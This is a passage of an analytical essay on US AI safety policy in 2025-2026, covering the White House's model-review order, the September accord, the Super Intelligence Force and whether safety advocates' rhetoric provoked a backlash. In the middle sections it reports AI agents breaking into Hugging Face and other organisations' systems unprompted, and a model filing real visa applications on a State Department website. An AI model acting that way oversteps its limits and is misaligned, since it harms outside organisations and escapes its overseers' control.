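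China was just as strong a rival on June 2 as on May 21. If the shorter period satisfied Trump, competition with China affected how long a review could take but did not prevent one. A change in Sacks's fear of licensing is a less likely explanation, because the draft already ruled out licensing. Bessent's side may also have persuaded Trump the second time. Frazier and Rozenshtein had described a White House where policy depended on whom the president had talked to last. Nobody has published a full account of the twelve days between those dates.

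The signed order gave the Treasury and two security agencies, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, 60 days to set up the testing and the voluntary framework. The Commerce Department, which had received companies' reports under Biden's order, had only a consulting role, through NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI. A technology industry source had told Axios that it was unclear what relevant expertise the Treasury had. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the Treasury's role might reflect Bessent's influence after Mythos.

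A model qualifies for review because of its "advanced cyber capabilities". Helping with biological weapons or tending to evade human control does not count. The White House stressed the review's narrow scope in a social media post quoted by O'Brien: "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Its stated reason for avoiding broader oversight was not the race with China but that such oversight would chill free speech and innovation, as Trump's party had said of Biden's order in 2024.

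Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called it "a step in the right direction", but worried that the NSA's director had enough discretion to "weaponize" it against companies in dispute with the government, such as Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year".

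Warner had a point, but Trump did not restore Biden's policy. Biden had required companies to report on their own tests, while Trump asked them to submit the model itself but did not require them to do so.

### Compulsion after all

Ten days after the signing, the government took a much harder line. It forced Anthropic to disable its new model on security grounds, Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* described the measure as a limit on the use of both models and said Anthropic publicly disagreed with it. Insurance Journal called the government's response the most significant official incursion ever into an AI company's operations.

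The order's clause on licensing did not prevent this, because Trump had written only that nothing "in this section" authorised a compulsory system. The government could still use any other powers it had.

The administration disabled a new model from one of the country's leading developers, which it would hardly have done if it cared only about the American lead. This is probably the strongest evidence from 2026 that officials would sometimes accept delay to avoid a danger. However, Semafor's article includes a prediction that the rule could make frontier development unprofitable or even illegal, because so many foreigners work on the models. That suggests the government was trying to keep the models away from foreigners, which a government preoccupied with China might also do. Trump's officials were also fighting Anthropic in court. They had tried to designate the company a "supply chain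 risk" after it refused to allow "all lawful use" of its technology under a Pentagon contract. That dispute may have made them more willing to act against Anthropic than against another developer.

The government also gained influence over who could use models before their release. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of early-access partners. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

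### From the July breaches to the September accord

In July 2026 AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The testing organisation METR later found that about 700 agents had taken part. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into other organisations' systems. Officials had worried about what people might do with Mythos, but these agents had attacked real companies without anyone telling them to.

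On August 3, SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported that White House cybersecurity officials had finished the outline of the voluntary testing framework. The breaches probably made the framework seem more urgent, but they did not cause it, because Trump's order had set a 60-day deadline that fell on August 1.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence responded more directly to the problem of agents. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) He signed it on September 29 with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

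- controls during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and meant to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team to check that the controls work and fix problems;
- outside auditors to assess the controls independently;
- an independent committee of the board to review the audits and make sure the company acts on them.

The accord is one page long and has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and spoke of "tremendous self-policing". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) interprets it as a move away from government scrutiny after the June order. The accord might still have legal consequences. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can influence what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

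Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies under existing law. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would give them an anti-competitive "moat". JD Vance had made a similar complaint in 2024 and in Paris, and it persisted even after a year of Mythos and rogue agents.

### Reporting incidents

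On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy across the government. Its first case involved a model that Anthropic had asked to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The State Department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

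The task force told developers to disclose such incidents immediately. "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," its leaders warned (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the White House said no new laws or rules came up at the task force's first formal meeting, on October 15. The next day, NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

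Clayton went a little further in a television interview on October 17. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he said Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and used the visa case to explain why the task force was considering mandatory reporting. Twenty-one months earlier, at the start of its term, the Trump administration had cancelled mandatory reporting of training runs and test results. The reporting it was now considering would cover accidents and breaches instead.

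Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that the task force also had to consider the potential downsides of excessive regulation. Vance was a member, and Sacks was an outside participant.

### Talks with Beijing

The United States and China resumed official talks about AI in May 2026, for the first time since 2024, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue, with a meeting due by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

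CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported Trump as saying that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent was more willing to discuss precautions. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying on November 10 that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

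Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This is broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but the American account comes from one official's television interview. The Chinese newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

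Both governments were still competing. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips, and China threatened countermeasures. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He did not think the military agreement had anything to do with competition.

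Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought Trump could approve the talks because he was confident that the US was ahead. If so, how secure a government feels may matter more than whether it has a rival. Beijing has tended to tighten its AI rules when it felt strong, which fits this idea. But in May Trump had used the same lead as an argument against reviewing models at home. Being ahead can make a government more willing to take precautions, or more worried that they will threaten its lead, so Chan's view explains the talks better than the cancelled signing.

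### How far does this count against the competition explanation?

Federal review may have returned in 2026 because a demonstrated danger outweighed concerns about competition. The timing supports this explanation, since officials had known about China for years and Mythos was the most obvious new development between the Action Plan and the June order. A danger also explains why the government's attention moved from hacking tools to rogue agents after July. However, the order imposed little on developers, who could ignore it or take part and give the government at most a month for review. Trump's willingness to sign it does not show how he would choose if a precaution threatened America's lead.

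Another reading is that safety returned only as a national security concern. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the June order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep America ahead. Three days after the signing, the White House also promised to speed up the use of AI for national security, according to Miami Herald's *US says it will speed development and use of AI*. On this view, we learn little from the persistence test, because testing for cyberattacks is part of the contest with China.

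This argument is partly right, but its definition of safety is too narrow. Biden's order also covered automated cyberattacks, and Trump's party treated the order as an obstacle to innovation. If that work counted as safety in 2023, it still does in 2026, even though different agencies do it. The administration's concerns also widened after July. The task force asked for a report on "model control and accountability", and the September accord deals with models that do things nobody intended. Both are closer to the loss of control the 2023 signatories feared than anything in the June order. Work on discrimination, which Trump's officials had disliked from the start, did not return.

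Frazier and Rozenshtein make the best argument for a third reading, that competition still set the limits. After the cancelled signing, they wrote that voluntary review had become the maximum in federal policy when it should have been the minimum. Trump's remark about brakes in September and his refusal to authorise licensing in his June order also support this reading.

Concerns other than competition with China also limited federal policy. The White House defended the narrow scope of its review on free speech grounds, and Ferguson worried that rules would protect established companies from competitors. Trump may also dislike regulation in general, and might have refused a licensing system even if China had no AI industry. Even so, the government imposed controls on Anthropic within two weeks of promising a voluntary process, which suggests that officials objected less to using power over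 AI companies than to being bound by a written rule. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned of this, quoting former White House adviser Dean Ball's description of the alternative to a settled process as "opaque and essentially lawless".

Voters may have had some influence too. Axios reported in May that Trump was trying to balance light regulation against growing hostility to AI, including among Republicans. Signing the order quietly was an odd way to win those voters over, though, and they had more effect in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats won both houses of Congress. By December a bipartisan group had formed an AI safety caucus in the House, and Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill to require more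 reporting of safety incidents.

Trump could still veto a binding law. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thought a strong AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but that the 67 Senate and 290 House votes needed to override a veto would be much harder to get. The Super Intelligence Force was due to report to Trump in mid-February 2027 and was still only considering mandatory incident reporting.

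## Would different words from safety advocates have changed the outcome?

Officials returned to model review in 2026 after seeing what Mythos could do to software, so there is reason to doubt that the wording of earlier warnings mattered much. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter "AI Panic", thinks it mattered a great deal. She gives the fullest version of the backlash explanation in her review of the year for Techdirt, *2024*, published in December 2024, before DeepSeek released R1.

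### From alarm to backlash

Weiss-Blatt starts in 2023, when two open letters took the fear of extinction from the fringe to the mainstream. They came from the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, which wanted a six-month pause in AI development. She quotes some of the year's most extreme remarks. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, put the probability of doom at 80%.

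In her account, this alarm led to proposals that went very far:

- The Center for AI Safety proposed banning open-source models trained with more than 10²³ operations. Meta's Llama 2 was already over that limit.
- The Future of Life Institute wanted stringent rules for models above 10²⁵ operations, and said that fewer than ten existing systems would qualify.
- Gladstone AI, in a report the US government had paid for, suggested that releasing some models could be grounds for jail.
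- A plan called "Narrow Path" asked for a pause of 20 years.

The proposals then mobilised people who had ignored the debate. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, was milder than anything on this list, but Hendrycks had worked on it with Senator Scott Wiener. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* describes academics, open-source developers and companies of all sizes becoming aware of the bill as the vote approached. Wiener admitted, "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is." Some investors and researchers were also suspicious of the warnings. In CMSWire's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, Garry Tan, head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, says that "doomers" may be helping large companies by accident, because only the biggest could afford heavy regulation. The computer scientist Andrew Ng thought some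 large companies were spreading the fear deliberately, to avoid competing with open-source AI.

The last step is to connect the Trump administration with this opposition. Weiss-Blatt says only that the new administration "seems less inclined to listen to AI doomsaying" and that Trump's appointees favoured American dynamism. Ten months later, Sriram Krishnan, the White House AI adviser, added a partisan element, arguing that the AI safety lobby had traditionally allied itself with the left and was angry about its lost influence (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

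Weiss-Blatt deserves some credit for foresight. In December 2023 she wrote that the campaign might backfire in 2024. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley 2024), which she published the following May with two opponents of heavy regulation, treated the warnings as a "technopanic", an intense public, political and academic reaction to a technology. The complaint about alarmism was therefore well developed before anyone in Trump's second administration needed a justification.

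Her evidence is good on the proposals and the fight over SB 1047, but thin on Washington. Biden's reporting duty began at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the Future of Life Institute's threshold and a thousand times the Center for AI Safety's, and it banned nothing. The duty Trump revoked was far milder than what the advocates had asked for, and he complained about censorship. *The Past and Future of AI Safety*, written by another opponent of SB 1047 for From the New World, claims that "a wave of legislators and regulators" changed their minds within six months of the bill's introduction, as a rebuke to the safety movement. This would be the best evidence for the backlash explanation if somebody had counted them and asked for their reasons. But the author attributes their change to "the available evidence", which could mean that they found AI less dangerous than they had feared, without resenting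 the safety movement.

### Sacks and the "doomer industrial complex"

David Sacks drew on Weiss-Blatt's research when he attacked safety advocates in November 2025. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports Sacks's claim that Americans distrust AI because of a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The money came from a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had been convicted of fraud. As proof, Sacks cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

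Two countries' attitudes to AI can differ for many reasons, so the poll is weak evidence about the donors. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the fears that the billionaires talk about. Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's foundation, said that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of AI's risks.

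Sacks's complaint that the warnings had persuaded the public also fits poorly with the claim that they backfired. If he was right, the backlash came from officials, investors and developers, while ordinary Americans moved towards the advocates' position. Polls on AI regulation are consistent with that, although they provide no evidence that the advocates' money caused the shift.

He also accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", meaning that it frightened people into passing rules that would suit it. Air Street Press's investors, who did not favor regulation, had already rejected the general version of this theory. They argued that large companies using safety to crush their open-source competitors should have supported SB 1047, but most large companies opposed it or tried to weaken it. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* says the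 bill's supporters enjoyed watching OpenAI, Meta and Google refute the charge this way, but that no opponent seemed to change his mind. Calmer words from safety advocates would probably not have persuaded people who still believed in regulatory capture after the largest companies had opposed the bill.

Sacks's attacks came after the decisions of January 2025, so they can't establish what he believed at the time, though he may have held these views all along. He declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong" in August 2025, two weeks after the Action Plan, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). His remarks on Anthropic and the donors came later still. By April 2026, he had left his White House post and started his own political fundraising group, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that month that he blamed the same "complex" for consumers' dislike of AI.

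### Leicht's mixed diagnosis

The policy writer Anton Leicht, who wanted safety policy to succeed, wrote *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* after the Paris summit. He blames both circumstances and the advocates. The circumstances were that opinion had swung against Democrats and technology regulation, both of which people associated with safety.

In his view, the advocates' mistake was to rely on a method that could work only once. In 2023 politicians knew they did not understand AI and were grateful to any expert who would explain it, so experts could argue for caution while explaining it. By 2025 politicians thought they understood AI, and they could look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. However well an advocate framed the case, a Republican would ask whether this wasn't "exactly what the other guys wanted last year".

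Leicht thinks the movement then had no other way to make politicians care:

- **Voters.** People tell pollsters they support safety rules, but they do not rank AI safety among their priorities. The movement had chosen to persuade elites and had little to offer the general public.
- **A party.** Safety was "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation" without being important enough to Democrats for them to defend it.
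- **Quiet bipartisan deals.** Congress often passes cheap, technical measures when nobody is watching. Safety rules looked expensive, partly because people thought they might lose the race with China.

Leicht doubts that different words would have helped. He warns advocates against renaming safety "security" while asking for the same policies, because officials would notice. Advocates had already added secure data centres and strict export controls to their programme, he writes, and it had not improved their reputation. He wants advocates to change the demands themselves. In a later essay, *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he adds that a movement built around a 2023 demand, such as a pause at the level of GPT-4, would be unworkable today.

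The Effective Altruism Forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* recommends different words, but it also criticises the public's lack of organisation. It lists a stalled bill in London, a slimmed-down act in Brussels and shelved disclosure rules in Washington, and says the side that "turns up organised at every stage" has not yet been the public.

Leicht's diagnosis has held up only in part. He advised against fighting for state laws because winning would damage the movement's reputation, but California and New York passed such laws and federal review still came back. He also said that a frightening incident might never come, or might come too late to help. Mythos and the July breaches came first, and were serious but not catastrophic. By November 2026 AI had also become a voting issue, though it was mixed up with the issue of data centres.

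### The case that the message hardly mattered

Before Trump's inauguration, Air Street Press argued the opposite view, that political and economic reality tends to reassert itself however loud a debate gets on social media. With Trump about to return, it wrote, this was "not the time to appear opposed to faster American technological progress". It acknowledged that a narrative "often leaves its mark", in this case through new institutions and research.

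In 2025 JD Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems escape human control during a race with China. An interviewer then asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) quotes him as saying he did not know. If America paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" He feared that Americans might end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. Vance had taken in the advocates' most alarming argument and was not mocking it, but he still hesitated because of China, and better wording would not have removed that reason.

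Nate Soares, the MIRI president who wrote that essay, nevertheless thinks words matter and that the advocates' words were too timid. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047 to say openly that AI threatened extinction and to write a law to match, but they didn't. Senator Ted Cruz still said that regulation would put America behind China, and Vance said that it would entrench incumbents. Soares concludes that politicians never understood the bill as a response to an extinction threat. They naturally took it for regulatory capture of an ordinary industry, because requirements such as annual reports were too weak for a bill meant to prevent everyone's death.

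One of the bill's authors told Soares the opposite, that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares concedes that each of them had found support for what he already believed, so the episode could not settle the question.

His newer evidence comes from about seven national security professionals whom he and Yudkowsky approached with a book arguing bluntly that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Five praised it strongly and one gave qualified praise. That is better than the backlash explanation would predict, but the sample is tiny, and elected officials who praised the book in private would not do so in public. His friend also pointed out that bluntness might work in 2025 where it would have failed in 2023.

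### A simple model

The disagreement is easier to follow with a model. This one is only an illustration. Suppose the turn requires a hostile administration, meaning one that took office having promised to undo its predecessor's AI policy. Suppose that such an administration also needs a reason to act, and that either strong rivalry with China or backlash against the warnings is reason enough. Then:

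turn = hostile administration AND (rivalry OR backlash)

| Hostile administration | Rivalry | Backlash | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | No |

The hostile administration, the rivalry with China and the backlash were all present in 2025. Under a hostile administration, either the rivalry or the backlash was enough to cause the turn, so neither was necessary. If advocates had spoken more carefully, they would have changed only the backlash, and the turn would still have happened because of the rivalry.

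If either competition with China or the safety advocates' warnings was enough reason for the administration to turn from AI safety, gentler warnings would not have changed the outcome. If the administration needed both reasons, gentler warnings would have prevented the turn. If hostility to Biden was enough, China and the warnings were both irrelevant. All three explanations fit what happened in 2025, so the events of that year cannot show which is correct.

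Rivalry with China was strong throughout the Biden years and backlash was growing by 2024, but the US did not turn from AI safety. This rules out a model in which rivalry is enough by itself. It doesn't favor the model over the other two versions, because all three require a hostile administration and so predict no turn under Biden.

The explanatory model fails for 2026. The administration, the rivalry and the talk of "doomers" were all still there, so according to the table, safety should have stayed displaced. Instead, Trump signed the June order on testing AI models before release. He still did not support safety rules in general. That spring, Platformer reported that his officials were pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon state AI safety bills.

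The obvious way to repair the model is to add the condition that officials have not yet seen a serious danger for themselves. There is evidence for this condition from before the model's wrong prediction, which matters because adding a condition afterwards can rescue almost any model and is usually a bad sign. In December 2024 a bipartisan House task force, which Weiss-Blatt quotes, advised Congress not to burden developers "in the absence of clear, demonstrable risk". Newsom and Lutnick used nearly the same phrase about other decisions. All of them had said, in effect, what would change their minds. The repaired model still predicts only a yes or no, so it does not capture the actual result in 2026, which was a voluntary review of one kind of danger.

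### If nobody had warned of extinction

Without the warnings of 2023, there would have been less AI safety policy for the US to turn away from in 2025. Leicht credits safety advocates' repeated meetings with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, with the founding of Britain's institute, the institutes that followed in other countries and the Bletchley summit. On his account, the US AI Safety Institute that Lutnick renamed might not have existed without this advocacy.

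Biden would probably still have issued an order on AI, because most of the harms he listed had nothing to do with extinction. The order might have lacked the reporting requirement for large models. Trump would probably have revoked it anyway, since he objected to censorship and left-wing ideas and was cancelling Biden's orders in bulk. The prediction about Trump is fairly reliable because it is based on what he said and did.

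The effect on investors is harder to judge. Marc Andreessen disliked the order's scrutiny of models above a computing threshold, the part most influenced by fears about powerful AI. Without that scrutiny, he would have had less to complain about when he endorsed Trump. But he had other reasons for the endorsement, and nobody knows how much it affected the platform.

The effect of the warnings also depends on the starting date. They may have provoked some losses after the end of 2024, but no federal body tested frontier models in 2022, and one still did at the end of 2025. Leicht observes that opponents usually find it hard to undo everything a movement has achieved. The advocates may therefore have gained more from their alarm than they lost in the backlash, though this is a guess, since the same institutions might have appeared later for other reasons.

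### If they had warned only of nearer harms

"Nearer harms" covers two groups of problems that Republicans treated very differently. One is discrimination, bias and misinformation, concerns that Trump's party had attacked as left-wing ideology since 2024. Advocates who had spent 2023 on these subjects would have met at least as much hostility.

The other group of dangers is AI help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Concern about these survived the change of administration best. A campaign limited to them might have kept more support, and it would have given Sacks less to ridicule. The evidence for this counterfactual is better than for most of the others, because officials did keep some subjects and drop others.

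There are two reasons for caution. First, SB 1047 was largely about such disasters, and its opponents still talked about China, incumbents and innovation. Second, the same organisations would have been making the case. Critics who knew that the Center for AI Safety feared extinction would have suspected that a bill about cyberattacks was the first step towards a pause. Leicht's point about renamed programmes applies here too. Only advocates who did not fear extinction could have avoided this suspicion, and they might not have campaigned at all.

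### If DeepSeek had never released R1

Trump revoked Biden's order before the market crash, so the crash could not have caused that decision. Weiss-Blatt and Air Street Press both described the change in Washington before R1 existed and explained it without citing a Chinese breakthrough, so the crash could not have shaped their accounts.

This is the most trustworthy of the four answers, provided that it is about the release of R1 and not the US–China rivalry. Without R1, there would still have been a Chinese AI industry, American export controls and people in Trump's circle who wanted to win. The effect on the Action Plan is much harder to judge. The White House valued open-weight models partly for geostrategic reasons, and R1 was the most prominent example of a Chinese company winning users abroad with one. Without it, that part of the Plan might have been weaker. OpenAI and Sacks would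 also have lost their best example.

### If Harris had won

If Kamala Harris had won the 2024 election, she would almost certainly have kept Biden's AI order, which she had presented to the world. The extinction warnings and the rivalry with China would have been just as strong, which suggests that neither was enough to cause the turn on its own.

A Harris administration would probably have kept the reporting duty and the AI Safety Institute but passed no major AI law. Leicht noticed that no prominent Democrat had campaigned on the party's record in AI regulation, and that Democrats said very little when Vance disowned safety in Paris or when the institute was in danger. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and Scalise had ruled out meaningful regulation in the House. A Harris administration would probably also have talked more about beating China as the years went on, since Biden's officials were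 already preoccupied with it.

The prediction that she would have kept the order is strong, because cancelling it would have taken a deliberate act and she had no motive. The prediction about her language is much weaker. European governments moved towards growth and competitiveness without electing anyone like Trump, though some of them were reacting to him.

### Can rivalry and advocacy be separated?

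Each of these counterfactuals removes one cause and leaves the others unchanged, which may be impossible because the fear of AI and the desire to win have a common source. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts into three groups, two of which agree about almost everything.

People who hold the "dominance doctrine" expect that once AI systems can do AI research, a small lead will grow by itself, because the leader's systems will improve faster than anyone else's. The leader will then use that advantage to build weapons and defences until it can neutralise its rivals with little harm to itself. People who hold the "extinction doctrine" expect similarly fast progress and similarly powerful systems. The two groups disagree only about control. The first group assumes that whoever builds such a system can keep it obedient, and the second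 thinks that nobody is on course to manage that.

A politician who hears that AI may soon be powerful enough to kill everyone may infer that it could also defeat any rival. Before he concludes that nobody should build it, he also has to accept a technical argument about whether people can control it. If he is unsure about that argument, he may decide that his country should build it first.

Sometimes the same person made both cases. Amadori and colleagues illustrate the dominance doctrine partly by quoting Hendrycks, whose organisation published the extinction statement, and Dario Amodei, who signed it. In one quotation, Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. Advocates had supported chip controls for much the same reason.

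In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus blames the advocates for what followed. He argues that by saying language models would soon transform the world, they gave AI companies free publicity and encouraged the White House to think the models were critical to the nation's survival. His main example is the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic over the use of the company's models. *The AGI Mythology*, from the AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry, goes further and claims that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

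Marcus thinks the warnings were exaggerated, but they could have made officials want to race just as well if they were true. He lacks a statement from any official that a warning had this effect. He appropriately hedges, writing that the Pentagon was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype".

The argument is also hard to apply to 2025, because several of the people who carried out the turn rejected the premise that the two doctrines share. In August 2025 Sacks welcomed the close competition among five American companies, and Axios took his post to mean that one model dominating all the others now looked far-fetched. Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. Both men were closer to the third view that Amadori and colleagues describe, the "replacement doctrine", in which AI automates a great deal of work without overturning the economy or the balance of power. They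 wanted to win a market, and a warning that AI would be decisive could hardly have given them that ambition, because they did not believe it.

The shared premise had more influence on Biden's officials, who expected AGI and responded by restricting chips and asking for safety reports. It may also have influenced Vance, whose fear of being "enslaved" by Chinese AI is part of the dominance doctrine. The causes were therefore connected, but probably less closely for the advisers who wrote the policy than Marcus suggests.

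Rivalry with China also gave Sacks and Krishnan a reason to attack the safety warnings. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks equated calls for stronger safety infrastructure with wilfully abandoning the AI race. The previous October, Krishnan had accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of trying to impose rules on the whole country through California and warned that overregulation could cede the field to China. Some of the apparent backlash against alarmism may therefore have been the race argument aimed at safety advocates themselves.

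The warnings thus intensified the rivalry slightly, and the rivalry made the backlash harsher. But the competition explanation depends on the rivalry America would have had without the warnings, which was already substantial. In 2021, two years before the extinction statement, Schmidt's commission had called for a large national response to China.

### Effects on timing, severity and the word "safety"

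Safety advocates' words could have affected the turn without deciding whether it happened. They had little to do with its timing in 2025, when Trump was keeping a campaign promise. They more plausibly affected the cancelled signing of May 2026. A source called the order "something doomers wanted", which reflected a reputation the advocates had partly earned. That reputation may have contributed to a twelve-day delay and a shorter period of government access, though Trump gave America's lead over China as his reason for the cancellation.

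The evidence points to a smaller effect on severity than the rhetoric suggests. Krishnan co-wrote the Action Plan, according to Nolan, and within three months of its publication he was publicly denouncing the safety lobby. Yet the Plan funds research on interpretability and on controlling AI systems, both of which that lobby favours. He and his colleagues seem to have disliked the advocates more than the research.

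The strongest evidence that advocates' words had an effect is the hostility to the word "safety". Lutnick dropped it from the AI Safety Institute's name but left the institute's tests much the same. Competition with China cannot easily explain this, because the old name placed no burden on American developers. Somebody must have objected to the word itself. The extinction warnings are one possible reason, as Vance's remark about "hand-wringing" and Sacks's talk of "doomers" suggest. Another is that Biden used the word for a programme that also covered bias and misinformation, which is closer to what Lutnick said.

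Calmer advocates might therefore have saved the name and perhaps spared themselves some abuse. But extinction talk does not always drive people away. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, published a resignation post that reached a huge audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that millions of people were discovering that leading researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or higher, and that the risk had become a gut-level question for lawmakers and investors. Less than three weeks later Trump signed an accord in which the largest developers promised outside audits. The July breaches probably did more to bring that about than Coxon's post, and Trump preferred to speak of "super intelligence". Still, the message Sacks blamed for turning people against AI was by then helping to put its dangers back on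 Washington's agenda.
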